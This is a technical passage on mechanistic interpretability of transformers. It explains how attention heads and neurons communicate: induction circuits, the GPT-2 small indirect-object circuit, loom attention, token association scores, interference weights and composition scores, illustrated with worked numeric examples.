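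To measure how much these paths matter, they ran a two-layer model several times with its attention weights fixed at the recorded values. In the first run, they kept the heads' outputs out of the residual stream, so only the direct path was active. In each later run, they added the head outputs saved from the previous run, which activated paths through one more head. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what the newly activated paths contribute. The single-head paths of the second layer contributed most, and two-head paths contributed little.

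In this model, a first-layer head mainly changed where second-layer heads attend. This effect acts through their attention scores, so the recorded attention weights already include it and it doesn't appear as a path to the logits. Looking only at those paths can therefore make the first layer seem less important than it is.

### The induction circuit

That first-layer head is part of an induction circuit, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the circuit raises the logit of B. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head marks every position with the token before it. The induction head then attends to positions marked with the current token and copies the token there.

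Take a text of a start token followed by A, B, C and A. Suppose the previous-token head writes perfect marks, and that a mark matching the current token adds 4 to the induction head's score. At the final A, the head computes:

| Position | Token | Mark: "preceded by" | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | A | start | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | B | A | 4 | 0.932 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
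| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

If copying adds five times a token's total weight to its logit, B gains 4.66 and A gains 0.17, which multiplies the odds of B against A by about 90.

Both steps are necessary. If the induction head does not use the marks, it gives every position a weight of 0.2. If the first head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to, the marks become mixtures of those tokens, and the induction head gives B a weight of 0.19 and the two A's a combined weight of 0.62.

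Key composition across positions links the two heads. The first head writes a mark at B, and the second head reads that mark when it attends from the final A. The second head then copies B's own embedding, which was in the stream from the start. The prediction therefore depends on both heads, although the path from B's embedding to the logits passes through only the second.

As a test, Elhage and colleagues gave their model random tokens in a sequence repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, although nothing the model had learned about which tokens usually follow each other could have helped. In larger models, they also found induction heads that rely on key composition with a previous-token head. (Where position embeddings are available in the stream, models have a second way to build an induction head, based on arithmetic with positions.)

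Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained models to predict sequences of ten possible states. Each sequence follows its own table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next, so a model does well if it can infer the table from the sequence. In a simplified attention-only version, they reduced the circuit to the two numbers that training mainly changed: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and how strongly the second layer matches the marks. If the current state is A, and A was earlier followed twice by B and once by C, an ideal induction head predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Only the second layer's single-head path contributes to this prediction.

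In their full model with MLPs, the second layer's queries, keys and values came mostly through the first MLP. A link between two heads can therefore include neurons that process the first head's output before the second head reads it, although the induction circuit doesn't need this step.

Several induction heads often do the same job in parallel. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only models on a matching task. Each input contains two images of handwritten characters, each with a random label, followed by another image of one of these characters, which the model has to label. The strongest of the eight second-layer heads reached 98% accuracy without the other seven, and those seven reached about 98% without it. Three previous-token heads in the first layer fed the induction heads, and any one of the three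 was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

Disabling the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so these heads affected accuracy almost entirely through the second layer. Unlike Elhage and colleagues, Singh and colleagues also found noticeable value composition, so the mix of composition types depends on the model and the task.

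### How the circuit forms during training

In this task, accuracy first stayed at 50% because the model was guessing between the two labels in the input. It then rose suddenly to 99.99% as the induction heads formed. To explain the jump, Singh and colleagues took a version of the model with a single second-layer head, fixed parts of the circuit in their finished state from the start of training, and let the model learn the rest.

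The jump lasted about as long as before when only the previous-token attention was in place, but it shortened from 200,000 training iterations to about 75,000 when the whole first-layer step was in place. When only copying was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to develop together: marking positions with the previous token, matching the marks, and copying the result. If success depends on the product of three quantities that all start near zero, improving one hardly helps until the other two have grown.

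Different features of the data also affect how quickly the model learns each part. It learned the match more slowly when there were more kinds of characters, and learned to copy more slowly when there were more labels. Either change delayed the jump.

Gibson and colleagues explain how the circuit starts to form even though each half is nearly useless without the other. In their task, the next state is slightly more likely than average to equal the one before the current state. The first layer's direct path to the output can use this correlation, so training gives the layer a weak preference for attending to the previous state. A second weak correlation increases the matching strength. Once both are large enough, they reinforce each other and the loss drops steeply. As their theory predicts, when they removed the first correlation from the data, previous-state attention initially grew with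 the square of training time instead of linearly. The first layer's parallel contribution therefore helps build the communication between positions, although the finished circuit doesn't use that contribution.

A model can also solve this task without induction, by memorising the probability tables seen in training and recognising which one produced a sequence. The memorising circuit communicates mainly through values. At every position, the first layer encodes a pair of neighbouring states. A second-layer head averages these encodings over the whole sequence, and the last MLP uses the average to choose a table. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the average from another sequence, the model predicted according to that sequence's table, which is strong evidence that the average determines which table the model uses.

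Models trained on fewer than about 94 tables went straight to memorising, because the memorising circuit developed faster than the induction circuit. Slowing the growth of previous-state attention roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorisation raised it tenfold. Above the threshold, the induction circuit formed first, but the researchers estimate that models trained on up to about 7,000 tables would still switch to memorising if training went on long enough.

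### The indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small

Models trained on ordinary text combine more steps. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. This is the two-name study whose measure Chughtai and colleagues criticised.

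They found a circuit of 26 heads, most of which take part in the following sequence:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. Previous-token heads mark "went" as preceded by "John". Induction heads at the second "John" find this mark and also signal the repetition.
3. At "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up the signal.
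4. Name movers, also at "to", copy the name they attend to. The S-inhibition heads' output changes their queries so that they attend less to "John", which leaves "Mary".

| Writer | Reader | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads at "went" | Induction heads at the second "John" | Across positions, through keys |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John" | S-inhibition heads at "to" | Across positions, through values |
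| S-inhibition heads at "to" | Name movers at "to" | Same position, through queries |
| Name movers at "to" | Logits | Parallel contributions |

There are parallel heads at every stage. Duplicate-token and induction heads deliver the same signal by different routes, and four S-inhibition heads act on the same queries. Three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, then add to the logit of "Mary". The two in layer 9 cannot read each other. L10H0 could read both, so the ordering rule alone doesn't make it independent of them. (Wang and colleagues also found heads that lower the right name's logit, and backup name movers that take over when the regular ones are gone, which a later section discusses.)

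A head's usual function isn't enough to explain its role in a circuit. For example, an induction head would normally copy "went", predicting that "John" is followed by "went" again. This circuit instead uses the induction heads' output as a sign that the name is repeated.

The evidence for the name movers is good. They gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in that name's direction. When the researchers applied the name movers' $W_{OV}$ to other names, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

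To find the heads that control the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced what each earlier head sent to the name movers' queries with what it sent in a sentence with three unrelated names. Doing this for any of the four S-inhibition heads reduced the lead of "Mary". They didn't examine the name movers' keys, arguing that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. The argument is convincing for "Mary" and the first "John", because the stream at those positions cannot contain information about a later repetition. It is less convincing for the second "John", because the duplicate-token heads write there, and their output could also lower the name movers' attention to that position through its key.

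The role of the MLPs is the larger gap in this account. The model still did the task well when any single MLP after the first was removed, but it could not do the task when all of those later MLPs were removed together. In the experiments, a link also counted as direct if it passed through MLPs but no other head, so some of the links between heads may depend on MLP neurons.

Heads may not be the right units for analyzing attention. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a model's attention weights into smaller functional pieces and found none confined to a single head. The paper calls this only indirect evidence that computations spread across heads, because a piece can have weights in several heads without all of them mattering.

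### Why links between heads cannot switch on and off one by one

A head can choose which tokens to read afresh at every token, but it cannot choose in the same way which earlier heads to read from. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*, describe this limit formally. They call each head's output a writer and each of its query, key and value inputs a reader. Between writer $i$ and reader $j$ lies a virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the product of the writer's output matrix and the reader's input matrix, which doesn't change after training. At one token position, the reader receives from the earlier heads

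$$u_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,V_{ij}\,o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the head's output before its output matrix, and $c_{ij}$ says how strongly the link is switched on for this token.

In a standard transformer, a link can be off only if a whole head is off. A head switches off by attending to a sink token, often the first in the text, from which it copies almost nothing. Each link's switch is therefore a product, $c_{ij} = g_i\,g'_j$, with one factor for the writer and one for the reader.

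Suppose a token needs links from writer 1 to reader 1 and from writer 2 to reader 2, but no others. Cutting the link from writer 1 to reader 2 requires setting $g_1$ or $g'_2$ to zero, and either choice also cuts a needed link. If the needed links are kept and all the virtual weights are non-zero, both readers receive the output of both writers. Training could instead place the two pairs in separate parts of the stream, but then writer 1 could not be linked to reader 2 for any later text.

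Spare heads can get around this. Each reader's role could have one head that reads only writer 1 and another that reads only writer 2, with one of them switched off at each token. But the number of heads needed grows quickly if every reader must be able to receive any one writer, regardless of what the other readers receive. GPT-2 small's last layer has 36 readers and 132 earlier heads to read from, so by Xiao and colleagues' bounds, each reader there would need 132 heads.

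The theorem requires every possible combination of links, but ordinary text may need fewer. It also leaves out routing by neurons, in which an MLP between the writers and the readers could copy each output into a separate part of the stream for the right reader. Xiao and colleagues' construction would need about 608,000 neurons for GPT-2 small's last layer, far more than the 3,072 in one of its MLPs, but they don't prove that a smaller one is impossible.

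The definition also doesn't capture how communication between heads can change with the text. It treats two heads as connected whenever their virtual weight is non-zero, but the later head may read only some of the directions in which the earlier head can write. A head that writes in different directions on two texts can therefore affect one later head on the first text and a different one on the second.

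### Loom attention

Xiao and colleagues' alternative, loom attention, lets every head select among the outputs of earlier heads at the same token before it attends to other tokens. Giving each head a separate attention weight for every earlier head would add many parameters. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the matrices that compute these weights would need about 70% as many parameters as the rest of the model.

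Their architecture, LoomFormer, instead adds a second residual stream at each token, a memory with a fixed number of slots. A head writes its output with a key $k_i$ that says which slots it goes into, and a reader uses a query $q_j$ to say which slots to read. The strength of the link is then

$$c_{ij} = q_j \cdot k_i$$

The model computes these keys and queries from the ordinary stream, separately for each token. With two slots, writer 1 can use the key (1, 0) and writer 2 the key (0, 1). Reader 1 then receives only writer 1's output if its query is (1, 0), and reader 2 receives only writer 2's output if its query is (0, 1). If the two queries are swapped at the next token, reader 1 receives writer 2's output and reader 2 receives writer 1's. When more heads write than there are slots, their outputs mix again. By default, there are twice as many slots as heads in a layer.

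LoomFormer also has a small gate that mixes the previous token's memory into the current one. This gate is an exception to the first section's rule that only attention moves information between positions. With the gate removed, the model kept 94% of its improvement over a standard transformer.

The researchers trained models of 432 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of English text. At the two smaller sizes, LoomFormer matched standard transformers trained with about 3.2 times as much compute, while needing roughly 3% to 4% more computation per token itself. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter version with the data and settings of Pythia, and another with mHC, a competing design that keeps several residual streams:

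| Model | Average accuracy without examples | Average accuracy with five examples | Perplexity on the Pile (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 56.3% | 57.3% | 6.63 |
| mHC-Pythia-2.8B | 58.8% | 59.9% | 6.24 |
| LoomPythia-2.8B | 59.9% | 61.6% | 6.02 |
| Pythia-12B | 59.9% | 60.8% | 6.01 |

The new models ran at 84% to 92% of a standard transformer's speed when generating or processing text, a larger slowdown than expected from their extra computation.

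In the second half of the layers, 74% of LoomPythia's heads were active at a typical token, compared with 23% in Pythia. This fits the idea that many heads in standard models switch off when their fixed inputs aren't useful for a text. Xiao and colleagues also attribute the larger gain on prompts with examples to these active heads, but they didn't test that link directly.

An experiment with the 432-million-parameter model separates the effect of rewiring from that of the extra memory. When the keys and queries were fixed across tokens, the gating limit applied again, but the model kept 56% of its improvement. It kept 90% when only the writers' keys were fixed, and 75% when only the readers' queries were. Changing the links at each token therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement at this size, and most of that comes from varying the readers' queries.

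## Comparing token association scores

Wang and colleagues needed many runs of GPT-2 small to trace the links in their indirect-object circuit. Token association scores are a quicker way to look for such links. They list the tokens a component responds to and the tokens it promotes, and are computed mostly from the weights. If an early component promotes the tokens that a later one responds to, the two may be communicating. Several measures are called token association scores, and they can give different results for the same component.

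### Scores for neurons

A neuron has a read direction $r$ and a write direction $w$, so it gets two scores for every token $t$:

$$\text{read}(t) = e_t \cdot r, \qquad \text{write}(t) = \tilde u_t \cdot w$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding and $\tilde u_t$ is its unembedding direction, as in direct logit attribution. The read score is the input the neuron would receive if the stream held only that token's embedding. The write score is how much each unit of the neuron's activity adds to the token's logit, before normalisation.

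A component with negative activity promotes the tokens at the bottom of its write list. Oskin found that in models with gated MLPs, nearly half of the components carrying a prediction have negative activity.

Earlier tokens reach a neuron through attention heads, so it can score them differently from the current one. Alex Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, computed such scores for the first layer of GPT-2 small. Six of its heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens they see, so their combined effect on a neuron is close to a weighted sum over the text:

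$$\text{input from context} \approx \sum_i \text{pos}_i\; c(x_i), \qquad c(t) = \sum_h k_h(t)\; r \cdot W^h_{OV}\, e_t$$

The factor $\text{pos}_i$ depends on how far back position $i$ is, and $k_h(t)$ combines how strongly head $h$ attends to token $t$ with some normalising constants, which Gibson estimated from a single text. For neuron 704, the tokens with the highest scores $c(t)$ include "UK", "favour", "Labour" and "centre", and those with the lowest include "favor", "color" and "Center", so the neuron apparently separates Commonwealth from American English.

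### Token tables for heads

A head connects two tokens, so its scores form tables with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. There is one table for attending and one for copying:

$$\text{attend}(s', s) = e_{s'}^\top W_{QK}\, e_s, \qquad \text{copy}(s, t) = \tilde u_t \cdot W_{OV}\, e_s$$

The first score is the head's match score between the current token $s'$ and an earlier token $s$. The second is how much the head raises the logit of $t$ if it gives all its attention to $s$. The test of the name movers in the indirect-object circuit checked whether each name scored highly for itself, which uses a small part of a copying table.

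*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) lists variants of these tables. Some researchers first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP, and others apply the final normalisation to the head's output. The choice can change the scores, because a head in a later layer never receives a bare embedding.

GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The entries in each table come from a matrix of rank at most 64, so training cannot set them independently.

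Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived what such tables contain early in training. They studied models with attention but no MLPs, whose weight matrices are themselves token-by-token tables. After a few training steps, the output matrix is approximately proportional to

$$B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes directly after it, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The matrices for attending and copying combine this table with another that records which tokens tend to appear earlier in the same text. The formulas are the same for every layer. Heads in different layers may therefore have similar tables simply because they learned from the same text, and a moderate similarity between two components is weak evidence of a link.

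### Neurons that promote a single token

In 2023, Miller and Neo found a neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large whose write score for " an" was far above its scores for most other tokens. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model predicted " an". A neuron they picked in a similar way for " though" was less specific, because it also promoted " however".

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) then looked for the heads that activate such neurons. In each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons with the highest write score for any token. For each neuron, they collected the 20 texts out of 10,000 that activated it most, and computed the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's read direction. They called a head active on a text if its dot product was more than two standard deviations above the average head's.

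One head was active for the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but inactive in "such as". The "number" neuron had one head for rankings ("peaked at number one") and another for identification ("passport number"). These heads collect information from earlier tokens and pass it to the neuron at the current position. The write scores only showed the neuron's output, so Neo and colleagues had to run the model to find the heads.

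Their evidence that the heads matter is statistically clear but modest. When they disabled a head, the token's probability fell more on texts where the head had been active, but the drop was small. They suggest that similar heads or backup heads may have compensated. GPT-4's written descriptions of when a head is active scored 0.575 on average at predicting its activity on new texts, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

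### The comparison rule

We can compare two lists of scores by subtracting each list's average from its entries and taking the cosine between the results. The subtraction removes any amount that a component adds equally to all logits, since such an amount has no effect on the prediction. The cosine is then the same as the correlation between the lists.

| Lists that match | What the match suggests |
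|---|---|
| A's write scores and B's write scores | Parallel contributions to the same tokens |
| A's write scores and B's read scores, with B in a later sublayer | Communication from A to B |
| A's read scores and B's read scores | A shared source |

Suppose A, B and C are neurons in layers 2, 6 and 9, with the following invented scores after the averages have gone:

| | Eiffel | Paris | France | green |
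|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A writes | −2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B reads | −1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| B writes | −1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| C reads | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| C writes | −2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

For A's write scores and B's read scores, the dot product is 2 + 16 + 0 + 4 = 22. The two lists have lengths √24 and √22, so the cosine is 22/22.98, or 0.96. The full set of cosines is:

| Pair | Write and write | Earlier write and later read | Read and read |
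|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.33 | **0.96** | −0.25 |
| A and C | 0.33 | −0.17 | **0.94** |
| B and C | **0.98** | −0.33 | 0.09 |

Each pair has one high value. A promotes "Paris" and B responds to it, so A may communicate with B. A and C both respond to "Eiffel" and probably share a source. B and C both promote "France" and may contribute to its logit in parallel. If all three suggestions are right, "Eiffel" raises the logit of "France" by two routes, one through A and B and the other through C alone.

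### What a match leaves open

A match does not show which token position the later component read. If B were a head with the same read scores, A could write at "Eiffel" and B, at "of" several tokens later, could read what A wrote, or both could work at the same position. The cosine would be 0.96 either way. The head's attention weights on that text show how much it attends to "Eiffel", but even a high weight doesn't show that it used A's write rather than something else at that position.

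The same is true of parallel contributions. The scores come from fixed weights, so they don't show whether B and C are ever active at the last position of the same text.

A match can also be wrong about the weights themselves. Take a two-number stream, a write direction of (1, 0), a read direction of (0, 1) and four tokens whose embeddings, also used for the unembedding, are (2, 2), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). Both lists of scores are then 2, 1, −1 and −2, and their cosine is 1. But the reader receives nothing from the writer, because the dot product of the two directions is zero. The lists match only because all four embeddings lie on one line. Real embeddings are far more varied, but they are still unevenly spread, so cosines between token lists and cosines between directions can differ. (The next section compares the directions themselves, without tokens.)

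Common words can produce false matches too. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) projected the residual stream of the model Phi-2 onto the vocabulary after "The hot dog was" and got words like "not", "made" and "more" in the middle layers. Words such as "crispy" and "delicious" appeared only after Tuomi subtracted the stream for "The cold dog was". If two components' lists both begin with such general words, their similarity may have little to do with any particular text.

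Tuomi also compared five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All five separated the same two meanings, but the ten tokens that best expressed the difference overlapped by only 0.08 on average. We therefore can't use a token list from one model to identify the same component in another.

### Token tables for each layer

The rule compares write scores based on the unembedding with read scores based on the embedding. This is reasonable at the two ends of the model, but a component in the middle reads a stream that many layers have already changed. Oskin tested how much these changes matter in his own model.

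For pairs of components that his tracing method had already connected, he compared the tokens that one component (the writer) promotes with the tokens that the other (the reader) responds to. The correlation was −0.02 when he scored the writer through the unembedding and the reader through its own layer's representation of the tokens. It rose to +0.28 when he scored both in the reader's representation, and the pairs did better than a random control in 76% of cases. Both tests used the same connections, so the near-zero correlation came from the wrong choice of scores, not from a lack of communication.

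Even the better correlation, 0.28, explains only about 8% of the variation, so it is weak evidence about any single pair. The test also started from pairs that were already connected, so it shows that connected pairs tend to match but doesn't measure how many matching pairs are connected.

To get each layer's representation of a token, Oskin places the token at a fixed position in several texts and averages what the layer's MLP receives there:

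$$\tilde E[l, t] = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} z^{(l)}(c, t)$$

Here $C$ is the set of texts and $z^{(l)}(c,t)$ is the normalised stream entering the MLP of layer $l$ when token $t$ is at that position in text $c$. The method needs no training. After subtracting averages, a neuron's read score is then the dot product of its read direction with $\tilde E[l,t]$ instead of with the embedding.

Oskin checked these scores by substituting 512 common tokens into other texts and measuring which of them activated each neuron most. The layer-specific scores correctly predicted nearly five of a neuron's eight strongest tokens, an agreement of 58.9% after correcting for chance. Scores through the vocabulary agreed only 7% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. Averaging each token's rank instead of its activity changes the agreement by 18 percentage points. Higher agreement doesn't always mean that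 training went well, since neurons from three training runs that went badly were easier to name than those from the successful runs.

The agreement also falls as the list gets longer, and with 256 tokens the scores did worse than a random choice. The cause is the activation function GELU, which has its lowest value at an input of about −0.75 and rises on both sides. An input of −0.75 gives an activity of −0.17 and an input of −3 gives about −0.004, so the token with the more negative input has the higher activity. Long lists of read scores therefore describe a neuron's input better than they describe which tokens activate it.

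The channels of an attention head don't have this problem, because there is no non-linearity between a channel's read direction and the value it collects. Over 256 common tokens, the agreement between the channels' read scores and the measured tokens was 0.84 for the top eight and 0.89 for the top 64. For neurons, the agreement fell from 0.60 to 0.28.

The weakness of write scores is that they work mainly in late layers. Oskin preferred to describe what a component writes by the predictions it contributes to, because the component's write direction alone narrows the candidates only to about a seventh of the vocabulary. Using predictions, he could describe what 48% of all components write. He had enough data to describe only 1% or 2% of neurons in the first layers, but 95% in the last.

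An experiment supports the write scores for the components they do describe. Oskin multiplied a component's activity by four in 360 trials across eight layers. In 97% of them, the model's output changed more for the tokens at the top of that component's write list than for the tokens on other components' lists. This is almost guaranteed for late components because they write directly to the logits, but it also held in the first layer.

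Many of the components most relevant to communication have no useful write list. About a quarter of the components in Oskin's model are never among the strongest contributors to any prediction. But when he looked for the components that feed the strongest contributors, a third of the most important ones came from this quarter, so a comparison based on the unembedding would miss them.

### Separating a writer from a sibling

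Suppose a component A is active whenever a later neuron C is active, and its scores suggest a link. Oskin distinguishes three possible explanations:

| Case | Route | What happens to C if A is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A → C | C changes |
| Sibling | source → A, source → C | C stays the same |
| Mediated | A → B → C | C changes |

Siblings are the components with a shared source from the first section. To tell them from writers, Oskin predicts how strongly each token $t$ drives a neuron by summing over all earlier neurons $v$:

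$$s(t) = \sum_v \omega_v\, a_v(t)$$

where $a_v(t)$ is the activity of $v$ on that token. For the direct explanation, the weight $\omega_v$ is the cosine between what $v$ writes and what the neuron reads. For the sibling explanation, it is the cosine between what the two neurons read.

Given one token that drives a neuron and one that doesn't, the direct weights ranked the driving token higher about 58% to 63% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The sibling weights did about equally well. This is expected if many siblings respond to the same tokens as the neuron, because their summed activity then reproduces the neuron's response even if none of them sends it anything. A ranking of this kind therefore can't show that a component is a writer.

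Removing components can, if we remove several at once. Suppose two earlier neurons have these activities on three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Direct weight | Sibling weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If we remove only the first neuron, the direct weights predict a loss of (1, 0, 0.5) and the sibling weights predict a loss of (0.2, 0, 0.1). These predictions differ only in size, so we can't use the pattern of the actual loss across tokens to choose between them. If we remove both neurons, the predictions are (1, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, 1, 0.6), which rank the tokens in opposite orders.

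Oskin removed 24 randomly chosen neurons at a time and measured how the later neuron's response to each token changed. The direct weights predicted the pattern of these changes better than the sibling weights did, by 0.059 on a scale where 0 means no difference. The sibling weights predicted almost nothing, scoring 0.0005. The result supports real communication between the neurons, but the effect is small in this model and applies to groups of neurons rather than any particular pair.

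Removing A changes C whether its effect is direct or mediated, so this test can't separate the two cases. Oskin relies on his search for small sufficient sets, reasoning that if A reaches C only through B, any sufficient set must contain B. His "direct" weights can also contain some mediated influence. He passes what $v$ writes through fitted maps of the layers in between before comparing it with what the neuron reads, and these maps include what the intermediate components typically add in response. A later section covers interventions that block one route and leave the others open.

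The test did help explain why some read lists seem to make no sense. Only 28% of a typical neuron's response to its top 40 tokens falls on tokens that the embedding places close together. When Oskin sorted the tokens by how many layers back their main supplier was, the remaining tokens separated into groups such as auxiliary verbs, clause openers and pronouns. A read list that looks jumbled can therefore combine several coherent groups of tokens from different suppliers.

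The sources of an attention channel's input are less distinct. Few earlier components provide even 2% of that input, so a channel that reads from many components at once may not closely match any of them.

### Large scores that have no useful effect

These comparisons assume that a high score is meaningful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic tested this assumption in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* by measuring how individual scores affect a model's predictions. They trained a one-layer model with four heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and left out normalisation so that every path to the logits could be written as an exact product of weights.

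The model can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction, and each gives its highest score to a different wrong token:

| Path | Token with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Direct path from the current token, "IN" | " Mrs" |
| Attention | "ely" |
| MLP | "ATION" |

"E" has the highest total score because it is the only continuation that scores fairly high on all three paths. This total is the same kind of sum as in the Colosseum example.

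Part of the direct path depends only on the current token, not on its position. In that part, the token with the highest score after "IN" is "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this score affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues call such a score an interference weight, which they define as a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. It can arise because the model has to fit 16.8 million scores between current and next tokens through a stream of only 256 numbers. Raising one continuation's score therefore also changes the scores of others, and training does little to correct changes that rarely matter.

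To find interference weights, they replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features. These come from a transcoder, a separately trained approximation of the MLP whose units are easier to interpret than neurons. They could then write out the whole model as six families of scores, most of which correspond to the token association scores above:

| From | To | Corresponding score |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Logit | Direct path |
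| Token | Feature | Read score |
| Feature | Logit | Write score |
| Token, through a head | Logit | Copying table |
| Token, through a head | Feature | Read score for earlier tokens |
| Pair of tokens | Attention score | Attending table |

(The tokens in these families also include positions, which have scores of their own.)

They measured two properties of each score. Its **effectiveness** is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. If $a$ lists the amounts that the score adds to each logit and $p$ the output probabilities, then

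$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

For a score $w$ that adds directly to the logit of one token $j$, this becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source. Its **helpfulness** is the average rise in the model's loss when the score is removed. A negative value means that the model predicts better without it.

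In an invented example, one score adds 3 to the logit of a token that has probability 0.0001 and never comes next. Another adds 1 to the logit of a token that has probability 0.3 and comes next 30% of the time. The first score is three times as large, but the second has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 200 times the first's 0.00045. The first score is harmful, because removing it lowers the loss by about 0.0001. Removing the second raises the loss by 0.09.

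The score from "IN" to "utions" is of the first kind. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective scores from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the scores by effectiveness, "utions" fell far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Under the comparison rule, interference on a single token can hide a link between two components or create the appearance of one. Add a fifth token to the example of A, B and C, and suppose it never occurs where any of these components matters. If A has a write score of 8 for this token and B has a read score of 0, the cosine between A's write scores and B's read scores falls from 0.96 to 0.54. If C instead has a read score of 8 for the token, the cosine between A's write scores and C's read scores rises from −0.17 to 0.63. The comparison should therefore give more weight to tokens on which the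 components have a real effect.

Large scores can be informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its highest write scores go to the tokens that encode Chinese characters, which helps the model. For another feature, looking only at the highest read scores would be misleading. It is active mostly on line breaks in program code, but the read score for a line break is only weakly positive, while the scores for other kinds of blank space are strongly negative. Attention supplies the signal that the text is code, and the negative read scores keep the feature from responding to the wrong tokens.

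Turner and colleagues then removed scores from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The loss on new text was originally 3.38 nats (units of loss computed with natural logarithms).

| Share of scores removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest scores first did much more damage at every level. The most effective scores were nearly all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful score was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But helpful and harmful scores were mixed in the middle range, so filtering by effectiveness leaves some interference.

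The number of helpful scores is still very large. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only slightly. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the scores provide 90% of the total benefit. But the six families contain about 331 million scores, so 2.43% is about eight million, more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units for a compact description, and that one based on groups of tokens, for example by language or part of speech, might need far fewer scores.

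## Measuring from the weights which components can read each other

Comparing write and read directions themselves avoids the false matches that token lists can produce, and the calculation needs no vocabulary and no text.

### The composition score

For two neurons, the comparison is a cosine between what the earlier one writes and what the later one reads. Heads read and write along many directions at once, so Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score for them. If the earlier component writes through a matrix $W$ and the later one reads through a matrix $R$, the score is

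$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a head that writes, $W$ is $W_{OV}$. For a head that reads, $R$ is $W_{QK}$ if the writer's output enters the keys, the transpose of $W_{QK}$ if it enters the queries, and $W_{OV}$ if it enters the values. A pair of heads therefore has three scores. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute value of the cosine.

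Wang, whose communication map applies this score to whole models, also gives its geometric meaning. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which it reads or writes, some more strongly than others. If $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared strength in its direction $k$, $q_l$ the writer's share in its direction $l$, and $\theta_{kl}$ the angle between the two directions, then

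$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\,q_l\cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

Suppose a writer in a two-number stream has the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, so that 80% of its squared strength lies along the first direction and 20% along the second. If the reader has the same matrix, $C^2$ is 0.8·0.8 + 0.2·0.2 = 0.68. If the reader has the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$, which weights the second direction more heavily, $C^2$ is 0.2·0.8 + 0.8·0.2 = 0.32. If one of the two matrices is rotated by a random angle, $C^2$ averages 0.5.

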